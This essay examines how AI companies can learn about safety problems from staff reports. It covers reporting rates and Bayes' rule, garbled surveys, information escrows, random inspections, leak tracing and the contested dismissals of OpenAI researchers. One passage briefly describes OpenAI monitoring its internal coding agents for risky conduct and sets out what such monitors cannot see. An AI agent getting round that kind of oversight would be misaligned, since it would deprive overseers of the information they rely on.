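If fear cuts reporting to 10% of real problems, the team learns almost nothing from silence, because the probability of a problem is still almost 5% when nobody reports one. A report also becomes less convincing, because a larger share of reports are false alarms. Suppose the chief executive considers a missed problem five times as bad as an unnecessary delay. It then makes sense to delay a launch when the probability of a problem is above one in six. A report raises the probability above that threshold if staff report 40% of real problems, but not if they report 10%.

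The table assumes that fear doesn't affect false alarms. If fear also reduced them by three-quarters, the probability of a real problem given a report would again be about 30%, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two reporting rates. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, is 40% to 5%, or 8, in the original example.

The ratio also makes a second report easy to add. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The first report multiplies the odds by 8, which makes them 8 to 19, or 30%. If a colleague finds the gap independently and reports it too, the odds become 64 to 19, or 77%. But if the colleague only repeats what the tester said, the probability stays near 30%. OpenAI's directors had a version of this problem in 2023, when much of what Ilya Sutskever told them came from Mira Murati.

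### Why a count of reports is ambiguous

The compliance team cannot tell from the number of reports what share of problems staff report. Suppose one team has 10 problems and reports 80% of them, while another has 40 problems and reports 10%. The first team files 8 reports and the second files 4, so an executive who compared the totals would worry more about the first team, even though the second has four times as many problems.

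Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer drug errors, but found that they recorded more. Her 1996 study, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, covered eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. In a separate survey, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists described how their unit worked.

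The units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Ratings of the unit's performance and of relationships between colleagues gave almost the same result. The pattern remained after Edmondson adjusted for how ill the patients were.

Her explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking largely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), nurse managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while those in the punitive units tended to wear business suits. One nurse in a punitive unit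 said that after an error she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

The best evidence for Edmondson's explanation is that the correlation between error counts and the manager's coaching depended on how the investigators found the errors. It was 0.79 for errors they knew about only from voluntary reports, and 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance, for errors they also found in patients' charts. If the well-led units had made more mistakes, the charts should have shown it too. But with only eight units, the gap between the two correlations could also be due to chance, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors people detected. The study is good evidence that a high error count can come from openness, but it only weakly supports the idea that open units are safer.

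### Hotline reports and later lawsuits

Public companies in the United States have had to run internal whistleblowing systems since 2002. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 of these companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such systems. It examined whether companies that receive more reports get into more trouble later, because they have more problems, or less, because they correct problems sooner. A higher volume of reports was associated with fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and with lower amounts for both.

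In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stubben and Welch gave some effect sizes from a 2018 draft. The draft used data on just over 900 companies, and the final figures may differ.

| Companies one standard deviation higher in use of the system | Pending lawsuits | Total settlement amounts |
|---|---|---|
| In the following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
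| Over the following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

That means a company that would otherwise have 100 pending lawsuits a year later would have about 96. The draft also found no sign that companies with more internal reports had more reports to regulators, which should reassure an AI company that fears an internal channel will encourage its staff to report externally.

The figures are evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a badly behaved company. If serious misconduct produced both reports and lawsuits, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits, and they did not. But the figures do not prove that the reports prevented any lawsuits. Well-run companies may encourage staff to speak up and avoid lawsuits in other ways, and in the draft, companies with weaker corporate governance used their reporting systems less. A company could also use early warning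 of a complaint to prepare a better defence, which would reduce settlements without making anyone safer.

Most of the reports also have little in common with a warning about an AI model. Personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment accounted for 54.9%, workplace safety for 8.1%, and accounting for only 0.7%, although accounting was the subject for which the law had required the systems.

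### Checking reports against another source

Edmondson could test her explanation because the investigators had found some of the errors without the staff's help. An AI company could similarly ask outside reviewers to check the records of a random sample of safety tests. If the reviewers found 20 serious gaps and staff had already reported 8 of them, the reporting rate would be about 40%, and the compliance team could use that rate in Bayes' rule. The estimate would be too high if some problems were so hard to spot that both reviewers and staff missed them.

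Automated monitoring can also serve as a second source. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI claims that its monitor flagged every incident with its coding agents that staff had separately reported, as well as others. But such a monitor covers only what an agent does and writes during a session. It cannot detect that a team skipped a test, a manager removed a result from a report or an executive overruled the experts. Nor can it identify a model that is dangerous because it does exactly what users ask. These concerns are about people's decisions, and a company still needs its staff to raise them.

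### Why the recipient should not be too predictable

A manager can often tell from what happens next that somebody has made a report. If a safety committee inspects a team only when it receives a report about that team, the inspection shows that somebody reported, even if nobody reveals a name. A team lead with something to hide can exploit this by threatening to make life unpleasant for the likely suspects if the committee ever inspects the team.

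*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which a principal relies on a monitor to report an agent's misbehaviour. The agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. If the principal's interventions follow reports too closely, these threats work and the monitor stops reporting. The principal does better by deliberately weakening the link between reports and interventions.

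Suppose a company has 100 teams and the safety committee receives reports about 10 of them. If it inspects only those 10, every lead who sees an inspector knows that somebody reported their team. If it also inspects 20 of the other 90 teams at random, only a third of the inspected teams were reported. The random inspections also give employees less reason to stay silent. Reporting then raises the chance of an inspection, and so of retaliation, from 22% to 100% rather than from 0 to 100%, because a silent employee's team may be inspected anyway.

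The committee could weaken the link further by not acting on some reports. If it inspected 60% of the reported teams, a report would raise the chance of an inspection only from 22% to 60%. This may be sensible for minor misconduct, since a committee that acts on 60% of many reports can correct more problems than one that acts on every report but receives hardly any. But ignoring 40% of warnings that a model might help someone make a biological weapon would be reckless. An AI company should therefore keep its inspections unpredictable by also inspecting teams that no one has reported, which would give the compliance team the independent count of problems it needs.

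Random inspections protect a reporter only if the inspection prompted by the report looks the same as the others. An inspector who asks for one particular missing file reveals that someone reported it, so the committee would have to ask every team for the same set of records. If only two people knew the file was missing, even an inspection that looked routine might not protect the reporter once the committee acted on what it found.

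### Survey answers with deliberate errors

A company that wants to know how common a problem is, rather than where it is, can add randomness to the answers it collects. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a method Warner proposed in 1965. Each respondent secretly rolls a die. Those who roll 1 or 2 must answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and the others answer honestly. Someone who says yes can always blame the die. The method fails when respondents are too nervous to say yes even when the die tells them to. If nobody says yes just because of the die, every yes must be a real complaint, and respondents can no longer blame the die.

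Boudreau and colleagues used a version called hard garbling, in which the survey system adds the errors. It records every yes as a yes and changes a fixed share of the noes to yes. Suppose an AI company asks 1,000 employees whether they have seen anyone skip or misreport a safety test in the past three months, and the system changes 20% of the noes. If 75 people answer yes and 925 answer no, the system changes 185 of the noes, so it records 260 complaints. The company can recover the true rate because it knows how many noes the system changes:

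True rate = (recorded rate − π) / (1 − π) = (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 7.5%

Here π is the share of "no" answers that the system changes. If the list of answers leaks, a manager who finds an employee's name next to a "yes" can infer only a 29% chance (75 out of 260) that the employee complained.

In Boudreau and colleagues' model, an employee who has seen a problem complains if

B + (1 − π) × (S − p × K) ≥ 0

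B is the satisfaction of speaking up, S is the good the employee thinks a recorded complaint does, and p is the chance that the record leaks. K is the harm from a leak, which grows with the manager's confidence that the employee complained. Suppose B is 2, S is 8, p is 30%, and K is 100 if the manager is certain. Without garbling, the total is 2 + 8 − 30, or −20, so the employee stays silent. With 20% garbling, the manager is only 29% sure. If K falls in proportion, to 29, the total is about 1.4, and the employee complains. The factor 1 − π also helps, because silence is no longer completely safe when the system may record a complaint under the employee's name anyway.

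The errors make the estimate less precise. If the system decides at random for each person whether to change a no, the number of false complaints varies, which adds a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points in the example. If the company instead decides in advance to set exactly 200 records to yes, whatever those people answer, the typical error falls to about 0.4 points. Fixing the number within small teams is riskier for the staff. If the system sets exactly two of ten answers to yes and the record shows three complaints, a hostile manager could work out that at least one is real.

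### The factory experiment

Boudreau and colleagues tried hard garbling at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to answer directly or with garbling, in which the system set about two in ten answers to yes. With some workers, the interviewers also spent time building rapport, or left out questions that would identify the worker's team and supervisor.

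| Type of harassment | Share who reported it when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

The figures in the table already exclude the false complaints that the system added. Building rapport had no clear effect overall. Leaving out the team questions made little difference, apart from a possible increase in reports of physical harassment. Workers apparently cared more about being able to deny a complaint than about how much identifying information the survey collected.

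A garbled survey is more complicated than a direct one, and the workers averaged less than seven years of schooling. Boudreau and colleagues therefore tested whether people understood it, then recalculated the results as if everyone who answered the test incorrectly had reported no harassment. The increases fell to between 3.6 and 3.8 percentage points but remained statistically significant. Boudreau and colleagues also asked both groups another sensitive question without garbling, about whether supervisors obstructed requests for leave. The two groups reported this at about the same rate, so the garbling script had probably not made people more trusting in general. Boudreau and colleagues still could not rule out that workers responded more to the script's reassuring tone than to the mechanism. They suggest testing this with a survey that uses the same words but guarantees only one yes in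 every hundred.

They also assumed that nobody made a false complaint. In Bangladesh, the stigma of reporting harassment makes this assumption plausible. At an AI company, an employee who opposes a launch might exaggerate, and garbling would make the exaggeration harder to detect.

The experiment also gives a rare estimate of how much a company's ordinary channels miss. Boudreau and colleagues asked workers directly whether they had used an internal channel. They calculate from the answers that the manufacturer would have known about threats against 3.7% of workers, physical harassment of about 1% and sexual harassment of about 1.9%. The garbled surveys put the true figures at 13.5%, 5.7% and 7.7% or more, so the ordinary channels picked up about 17% to 27% of the cases. If staff at an AI company reported only 20% of real problems, the absence of a report would lower the probability of a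 problem from 5% to just 4.2%.

An AI company could use a garbled survey to learn whether skipped tests are rare or routine, but not to stop a particular launch, because it would not know which complaints were real or which tests they concerned. Nor could it fairly dismiss a manager over a recorded complaint that the system might have generated. Boudreau and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as training the manager or conducting a more thorough annual review. An AI company could also repeat some of the safety tests for a team with several recorded complaints.

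They add that mild responses may suit senior management, since organisations sometimes avoid strong evidence for fear of consequences they can't control. Stubben and Welch describe a similar fear that a court could order a company to hand over its hotline records. A garbled record is of little use to someone suing the company, so executives might be more willing to collect it.

### Information escrows

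Several people at an AI company may each know part of a problem. For example, a tester knows that the team skipped a test, an engineer knows that someone changed the model after the other tests, and a contractor knows that a safety filter fails in one language. Each may think their own part is too minor to report.

Suppose three reports each have a likelihood ratio of 3, and the probability of a serious problem starts at 5%. Any one report raises it to 14%. If the reports are independent evidence, two raise it to 32% and all three to 59%. A chief executive who delays a launch when the probability reaches one in six (about 17%) would delay it after any two reports, but not after only one.

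An information escrow is a third party that holds reports and releases them only when a set condition is met. Ayres and Unkovic described such escrows in a 2012 law review article, and Boudreau and colleagues explain that they are meant to help several victims coordinate their reports. An AI employee might write down what they know, name the model or people concerned, choose who should eventually receive the report, and set a condition for its release, such as somebody else reporting the same problem. The escrow then keeps the report confidential until it receives a second one that matches, and passes both to the chosen recipient, who hears from two people at once.

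This arrangement reduces the fear of being the only one to speak. In Ercole's model of the National Health Service, a report fails unless colleagues support it. The escrow avoids this problem by identifying that support before anyone has to take a side in public.

Reports are easy to match when victims accuse the same named person. The tester's, engineer's and contractor's reports are harder to match because each describes a different fault. A system that looked for similar reports would miss the connection, so the escrow would have to match them by model or planned launch, or employ someone with enough technical knowledge to see that they are related. That person would learn a lot of confidential information, and employees would have to trust them with it.

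An escrow also has to attract many more reports than an ordinary channel to be worth the wait. If each of the three employees has a 10% chance of reporting openly, the company hears from at least one of them 27% of the time. If each has a 30% chance of using an escrow that needs two reports, it releases something only 22% of the time, and in another 44% of cases it holds a single report that nobody who could act on it has read. If each has a 50% chance of using it, the chance of a release rises to 50%. The escrow could leave fewer reports unreleased by contacting the author a week before the launch and asking whether to send the report on alone.

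The factory survey suggests that stranded reports could be common. On teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, the chance that a second worker also reported it was only 8%. For threats, it was 17%. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that escrows are unlikely to help when victims are this isolated. But the survey covered about seven workers per team, and teams averaged 53 members. If 7.7% of such a team had experienced sexual harassment, that would be about four people. Teams typically had two supervisors, so an escrow open to every worker might find a match far more often than the survey suggests. However, if only one tester has noticed a problem, an escrow that waits for a second report will not release the first.

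*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) makes a more theoretical objection. In its model with two potential accusers, keeping their reports secret unless both accuse the same person cannot produce both highly informative reports and few offences. The model assumes that the potential offender considers the reporting rules when deciding whether to commit offences. That could describe a manager who skips tests to meet a deadline, but not an unexpected flaw in an AI model, which arises regardless of how staff report it.

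An escrow for AI staff would need to be independent of the companies and have access to lawyers. Psst.org, a non-profit that supports tech whistleblowers, is the kind of organisation that could provide one, and its co-founder Jennifer Gibson is qualified to practise law in California. AIWI's Third Opinion service does part of what an escrow does. Employees with a concern can put questions anonymously to independent experts, whom they choose together with AIWI, over a secure platform and without revealing confidential information. This lets someone outside the company assess the concern before the employee decides whether to report it. Unlike an escrow, the service doesn't match one employee's concern with another's or release anything when a condition is met.

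This could help a tester who is unsure whether a danger is real. In an earlier example, a tester thought there was a 30% chance that a model's strange behaviour was a real problem, but would report it only if the chance was above 40%. Suppose an expert judges such questions correctly 80% of the time. If the expert thinks the problem is real, the probability rises to 63%, and the tester reports it without waiting another week for more tests. An expert who cannot see the confidential logs may be right only 60% of the time, in which case the same answer raises the probability to 39% and the tester does not report it.

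## How companies trace the source of a report or leak

Testers can consult an outside expert through Third Opinion or report through OpenAI's own channel without giving their names, but they can sometimes still be identified. To find the source of a disclosure, a company has to detect that information has left and then identify who passed it on.

A company can easily detect a leak to a journalist because it can read the article. An external report may go unnoticed for months, until a regulator asks a question that only an insider could have prompted. The information in an internal report never leaves the company, so a manager who tries to find out who wrote one is not stopping a leak.

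If an article quotes a document, the company can tell that somebody disclosed it, but the record of who opened the document shows only who could have done so.

### Anonymity sets

An anonymity set is the group of people who, on the available evidence, could have been the source. If a newspaper quotes an internal document that 400 employees can open, then without other evidence each of them has a 0.25% chance of being the source. If only 30 of them opened it in the week before the article, the chance for each of those 30 rises to 3.3%. If the article also repeats a remark from a meeting that only three of the 30 attended, the chance for each of those three rises to 33%.

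That last figure is right only if the source must be one of the three. One of them may have repeated the remark to a colleague, who then called the reporter. If there is a 40% chance that the source was somebody else, the chance for each of the three is 20%.

Safety reports often come from much smaller groups. Suppose a team consists of a lead and four testers, and the lead learns of an anonymous report that the team skipped some tests. If nobody else knew, there are only four suspects. If one of them complained about the skipped tests at a meeting the week before, the lead may consider that tester ten times as likely to have written the report as each of the others. By that estimate, the chance that this tester wrote it is 10/13, or 77%. There is a 23% chance that the lead suspects the wrong person, and an innocent tester may suffer as a result.

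Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Snitches Get Stitches*, looked through the published cases of Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity. In most of them, only a few people, sometimes just one, had known about the wrongdoing. Edward Snowden, who gave journalists classified documents about American surveillance, was one of tens of thousands of technical staff, so his case is not typical. Software that hides who sent a message does little to protect the sender when only a few people could have written it.

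### What AI companies are known to do

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a February 2026 account from The Information, a technology news site. When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly feeds the text into a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool finds files and channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them, which gives the team a set of possible sources. The account comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

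Such a search can easily point to the wrong people. Suppose a tool flags the real source 90% of the time and each innocent employee 1% of the time. In a company of 4,000, it would flag about 40 innocent people, so a flagged person would have only about a 2% chance of being the source. If other evidence had already narrowed the suspects to 30, a flagged person would have about a 76% chance. An investigator who gives a flag the same weight in both cases will accuse a lot of innocent people.

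More is known about dismissals. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information first reported in 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The reporters did not know what either was supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner has since given a long account of his case.

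### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023, on a team looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wrote a memo that year calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or most important technical secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. By his account, the board then pressed management about security, management was angry with him, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

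In the spring of 2024, an OpenAI lawyer questioned an employee about his views on AI, his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done during the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return. OpenAI searched his digital records and then dismissed him for leaking.

The alleged leak was a document of ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people. Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for comments months earlier. He says that this was normal at OpenAI at the time and that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public because OpenAI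 had announced a four-year plan for his team's work. The company also accused him of being unforthcoming, because he had not remembered whom he sent the document to, and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked.

He says OpenAI told him that the earlier warning over the security memo was why it was firing him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI denies that the memo was a reason. A spokesperson said the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) likewise gives leaking as the official reason for his firing.

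The accounts also disagree about the security incident. The New York Times connected Aschenbrenner's memo with a hacker's theft of technical details from OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023. According to CryptoSlate, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had dealt with that incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner says the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo as an employee. Either the accounts describe different incidents, or at least one has the order wrong.

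Sending the memo to board members was a skip-level internal report, whatever his managers thought of it. Sharing the document is harder to classify. If OpenAI let staff send safety ideas to outside researchers and the document contained nothing confidential, he was asking for ordinary feedback. If the planning date was confidential and nobody had authorised him to share it, he leaked the document, even if he meant well and did no harm. His colleagues would know what was normal, and he says that the few dozen former colleagues he spoke to were astonished. But he chose which colleagues' reactions to report, and OpenAI has not published its evidence.

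The order of events in his account matters more than the label. He says OpenAI examined a particular employee and then found the document, rather than noticing a document was missing and looking for who took it. Searching one person's records this way will often turn something up. Suppose a strict reader could object to a line in 2% of the documents employees share outside the company. An employee who has shared 50 documents then has a 64% chance of having broken the rules at least once. If the company examines only the records of people who annoy their managers, most of the rule-breakers it finds will come from that group.

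Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* commented that, by the employee's account, OpenAI seemed to be looking for a reason to fire him. Izmailov's dismissal is weak evidence against this, since nobody has reported that he wrote a memo raising security concerns. It would be stronger evidence if we knew what he was accused of leaking.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

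On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three more researchers. Based on Wall Street Journal reporting, the Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, including in work involving an external organisation that evaluates AI models.

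Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said it didn't tell him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

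UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* reports Wang's account that OpenAI dismissed her over access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked to have it removed when the work was done, and that she later opened a confidential email by accident and told the executive. An access log would record that she opened the email, but not whether she did so by accident.

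In an open letter, the three fired researchers said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives in their dealings with outsiders. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI models that are harder to monitor. OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

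Some evidence supports OpenAI's position. Korbak wrote publicly in September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and was glad he was allowed to say so. By then, he had evidently not lost his job for public criticism alone. But OpenAI has not explained which conduct it found unacceptable, so researchers who talk to METR cannot know what to avoid. Aschenbrenner's former colleagues had the same problem in 2024.

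### A game between a source and a boss

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues also model leaking as a game, in which an employee decides whether to give a reporter evidence of a boss's wrongdoing. If the reporter does not trust the employee, the story goes no further. If the reporter does, the boss can spend resources to suppress the story, without knowing how the public will react. This effort changes the outcome only if the public is neutral, because the story fails anyway if the public sides with the boss and comes out anyway if it sides with the reporter. The boss then decides whether to identify and punish the employee. Once a story is out, a regulator may protect the employee, but the boss must decide before knowing whether that protection will work. In the full game, the boss can also stop the reporter before publication, but the following example omits this step.

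Solving the game means starting with the last decision and working backwards. Suppose the boss gains 3 from punishing the employee and loses 1 by identifying them. If the story has died, no regulator steps in, and the boss gains 2 by going after the employee. If the story is out and the regulator protects the employee half the time, the boss gains 3 half the time and loses 1 every time, for an average gain of 0.5. The boss therefore goes after the employee in both cases.

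One step earlier, the boss decides whether to suppress the story. Suppose publication lowers the boss's payoff by 10, suppression lowers it by 2, and the public has a 20% chance of siding with the boss, a 30% chance of siding with the reporter and a 50% chance of being neutral. If the public is neutral, suppression avoids the loss of 10 and raises the gain from punishing the employee by 1.5, for a total benefit of 11.5. Because the chance of neutrality is 50%, the expected benefit is 5.75, which is more than 2, so the boss suppresses the story.

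The employee can foresee all this. Suppose they value publication at 10 and punishment at −20. There is a 70% chance that the story is never published and the boss punishes them. In the other 30% of cases it is published, and they end up with 10 if the regulator protects them and −10 if not, an average of zero. The expected value of going to the reporter is therefore −14, or −11.2 if there is an 80% chance that the reporter trusts them in the first place, so the employee says nothing.

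| What changes | Does the boss suppress the story? | When does the boss go after the employee? | Employee's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Always | −11.2 |
| The regulator protects 80% of the time | Yes | Only if the story dies | −8.8 |
| Suppression costs 10 | No | Always | −3.2 |
| Both of these | No | Only if the story dies | +3.2 |
| Identification costs 4 | Yes | Never | +2.4 |

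In this example, making identification too expensive is enough on its own, even though most stories still go unpublished. A better regulator can help only after publication, so that change alone is insufficient. Going straight to the regulator also helps. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues show that the game can be adapted to this case by removing the reporter and the public. With 80% protection, the employee's payoff would then be the full 10.

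Automated searches have the opposite effect. If identifying the person who wrote a published story has a cost of 1, the boss leaves that person alone when the regulator's protection works more than 67% of the time. If software cuts the cost to 0.1, the protection has to work more than 97% of the time.

The game leaves out innocent suspects. In the game, the boss always finds the right person, but a real manager may punish the wrong one and still frighten everyone else. Both players also know all the probabilities, which no employee at an AI company does.

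### How much a group can reveal safely

If many people know the same secret, they may be able to reveal it together without exposing any one of them. In *Information Theoretical Cryptogenography*, Jakobsen (2014) imagines that some Londoners know a password, the name of a museum, and all visit that museum at an agreed time. An observer notices that it is unusually full and learns the password, but most of the visitors are there by chance, so no single visitor looks guilty.

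Jakobsen works out the limits of this approach. He measures the suspicion of a person as −log₂(1 − c), where c is the probability an observer gives to that person being a leaker. He then proves that the information a group reveals can never exceed the total expected rise in its members' suspicion. If the leakers can hide in as large a crowd as they like, and none of them wants c to rise above a chosen limit, the most that each can reliably reveal is

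−log₂(1 − c)/c − log₂(e) bits

where e is about 2.718 and one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With a limit of 50%, that is 0.56 bits per leaker. With a limit of 95%, it is 3.1 bits. Picking out one of 1,000 possible answers takes about ten bits, so it needs about 18 leakers at the lower limit and 4 at the higher one. A memo containing 3,000 bits that nobody could have guessed would need about 5,400 leakers at the lower limit.

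A small team can reveal almost nothing this way. Suppose each of five people has a 20% chance of being a leaker, independently of the others, and nobody wants that chance to rise above 50%. Jakobsen's bound then limits the whole team to 0.39 bits, less than one yes-or-no answer. A useful safety report contains far more information, such as which test the team skipped and when.

The proof assumes that the observer sees everything the recipient sees and has unlimited computing power, so encryption can't help. A company often sees much less. If the five-person team's report goes to a regulator who keeps it from the company, the limit does not apply, and the report can be as detailed as its author likes. A recipient who can keep a secret therefore protects a member of a small team better than any method of sending the message.

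### Why leaders put up with leaks

Companies do not pursue every leak they could. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, David Pozen attributes the same restraint in the US government to the benefits that leaders get from leaks. One benefit is that unauthorised leaks make it harder to recognise plants, which are disclosures that leaders have approved but want to pass off as leaks. If a government punished every unauthorised leak, readers would assume that it had approved whatever still got out.

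Some of this applies to AI companies. An executive who wants to test a product idea by leaking it to a reporter needs other leaks to hide among. A rumour that the next model is astonishing may help attract investors and recruits, so the company has little reason to find out who started it.

But a company has more to lose from leaks than a government department in some ways, because competitors can copy a training method within weeks. It can also punish leakers more easily, since many American companies can dismiss an employee without proving anything to anyone, while a government has to persuade a court to imprison one. Hundreds of officials in Washington have their own reasons to talk to reporters and to tolerate others who do, but at an AI company, one chief executive may decide whose leaks to forgive. Pozen's argument therefore seems to explain companies' tolerance of flattering leaks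 better than their response to damaging ones.

Tolerating unapproved sharing also puts employees who raise safety concerns at risk. If a company bans all such sharing but rarely enforces the ban, nearly everyone breaks it, and managers can enforce it against whomever they like. Suppose 100 employees have shared documents without permission, 10 of them have criticised the company's safety record, and the company dismisses 5 people, 4 of them critics. The critics' risk of dismissal was 40% and everyone else's about 1%, though all 100 had broken the same rule. Each dismissal would look justified to outsiders, who couldn't notice the pattern without knowing how many people had broken the rule and kept their jobs.

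### Does tracing deter only harmful leaks?

AI companies have good reasons to trace some leaks. An employee who sells a model's weights to a foreign government could do enormous harm, and Aschenbrenner himself complained in a memo that OpenAI was too easy to steal from. A company might say that tools meant to catch thieves pose no threat to staff who report through the proper channels.

A program that traces leaks by matching a news article against internal files and listing who could open them could do the same with an anonymous hotline report, or with a question from California's attorney general. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used its search this way. The law may forbid the company from punishing the person it finds, but if that person were fired, they would have to prove why. If the company also reacts to leaks by letting fewer people see sensitive information, the lists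 get shorter and it becomes easier to identify who made a report.

Tracing can deter reports even if the company never uses it on them, because employees can only guess at their risk of retaliation. The engineer in the earlier example spoke up about a dangerous release because the expected benefit, 20, outweighed the expected harm from retaliation, 15. If reading about the search tool raises the engineer's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 30% to 45%, the expected harm rises to 22.5 and the engineer stays silent. The same fear may not stop someone whom a competitor has offered several million dollars to steal information, because that person has a much larger reason to take the risk.

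A promise to search only for harmful leaks will not reassure the engineer much, because nobody outside the security team can check it. The promise would be more convincing if an outside auditor, or a board committee that does not answer to the chief executive, had to approve each search in advance and record what prompted it. The company could then publish the number of searches and confirm that none started from a safety report.

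## What outsiders can infer when nothing leaks

Employees who fear that their company will trace a disclosure to them may never reveal what they know. A regulator or journalist can't distinguish their silence from that of people with nothing to reveal. Outsiders can still learn something from silence if they can roughly estimate how many people would know about a hidden danger or secret AI project, and how likely each of them would be to talk.

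### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose N people know a secret, and each discloses it at a rate of r a year. The chance that one of them does so on a given day is about r/365. The chance that this person stays silent for t years is therefore (1 − r/365) to the power 365t, which is almost exactly exp(−rt), where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x. If the N people decide independently, the chance that they all stay silent is exp(−rNt), so

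P(at least one disclosure) = 1 − exp(−rNt)

At an invented rate of one insider in a thousand talking each year, the chance of at least one disclosure over three years is about 45% with 200 insiders and about 6% with 20.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding something. Of 1,000 such companies, 200 would be hiding something. If each had 200 insiders, about 110 of those 200 companies would go three years without a disclosure. The other 800 would also be silent, if nobody makes things up. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a silent company is hiding something is 110 out of 910, or about 12%.

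| Insiders | Chance of a disclosure within six months | Chance within three years | Outsider's suspicion after three silent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 6% | 19% |
| 200 | 10% | 45% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 63% | 99.8% | 0.06% |

Silence is therefore good evidence against a secret that thousands of people would have to share, but poor evidence against one that far fewer would share. With 200 insiders, it would take nearly eight years of silence to bring the suspicion down to 5%, and with 20 it would take 78 years. A company can train a model and put it to use within months, so the six-month column is often the most relevant to a safety decision.

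### How often do insiders talk?

Nobody can observe r directly. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated it from known scandals. He wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out long ago.

In his model, p is the chance that one participant exposes the secret in a given year. All N participants stay silent for a year with probability (1 − p)^N, so Grimes sets the yearly rate of exposure at 1 − (1 − p)^N. The chance of exposure within t years is then

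1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

In a small group, the yearly rate is very close to p × N, so this formula gives almost the same answer as the simpler one above. In a very large group, it gives a lower chance of exposure than the simpler one, because the yearly rate can never exceed 1. Grimes calculates that a hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95% chance of exposure after 3.7 years. The simpler formula gives 1.8 years.

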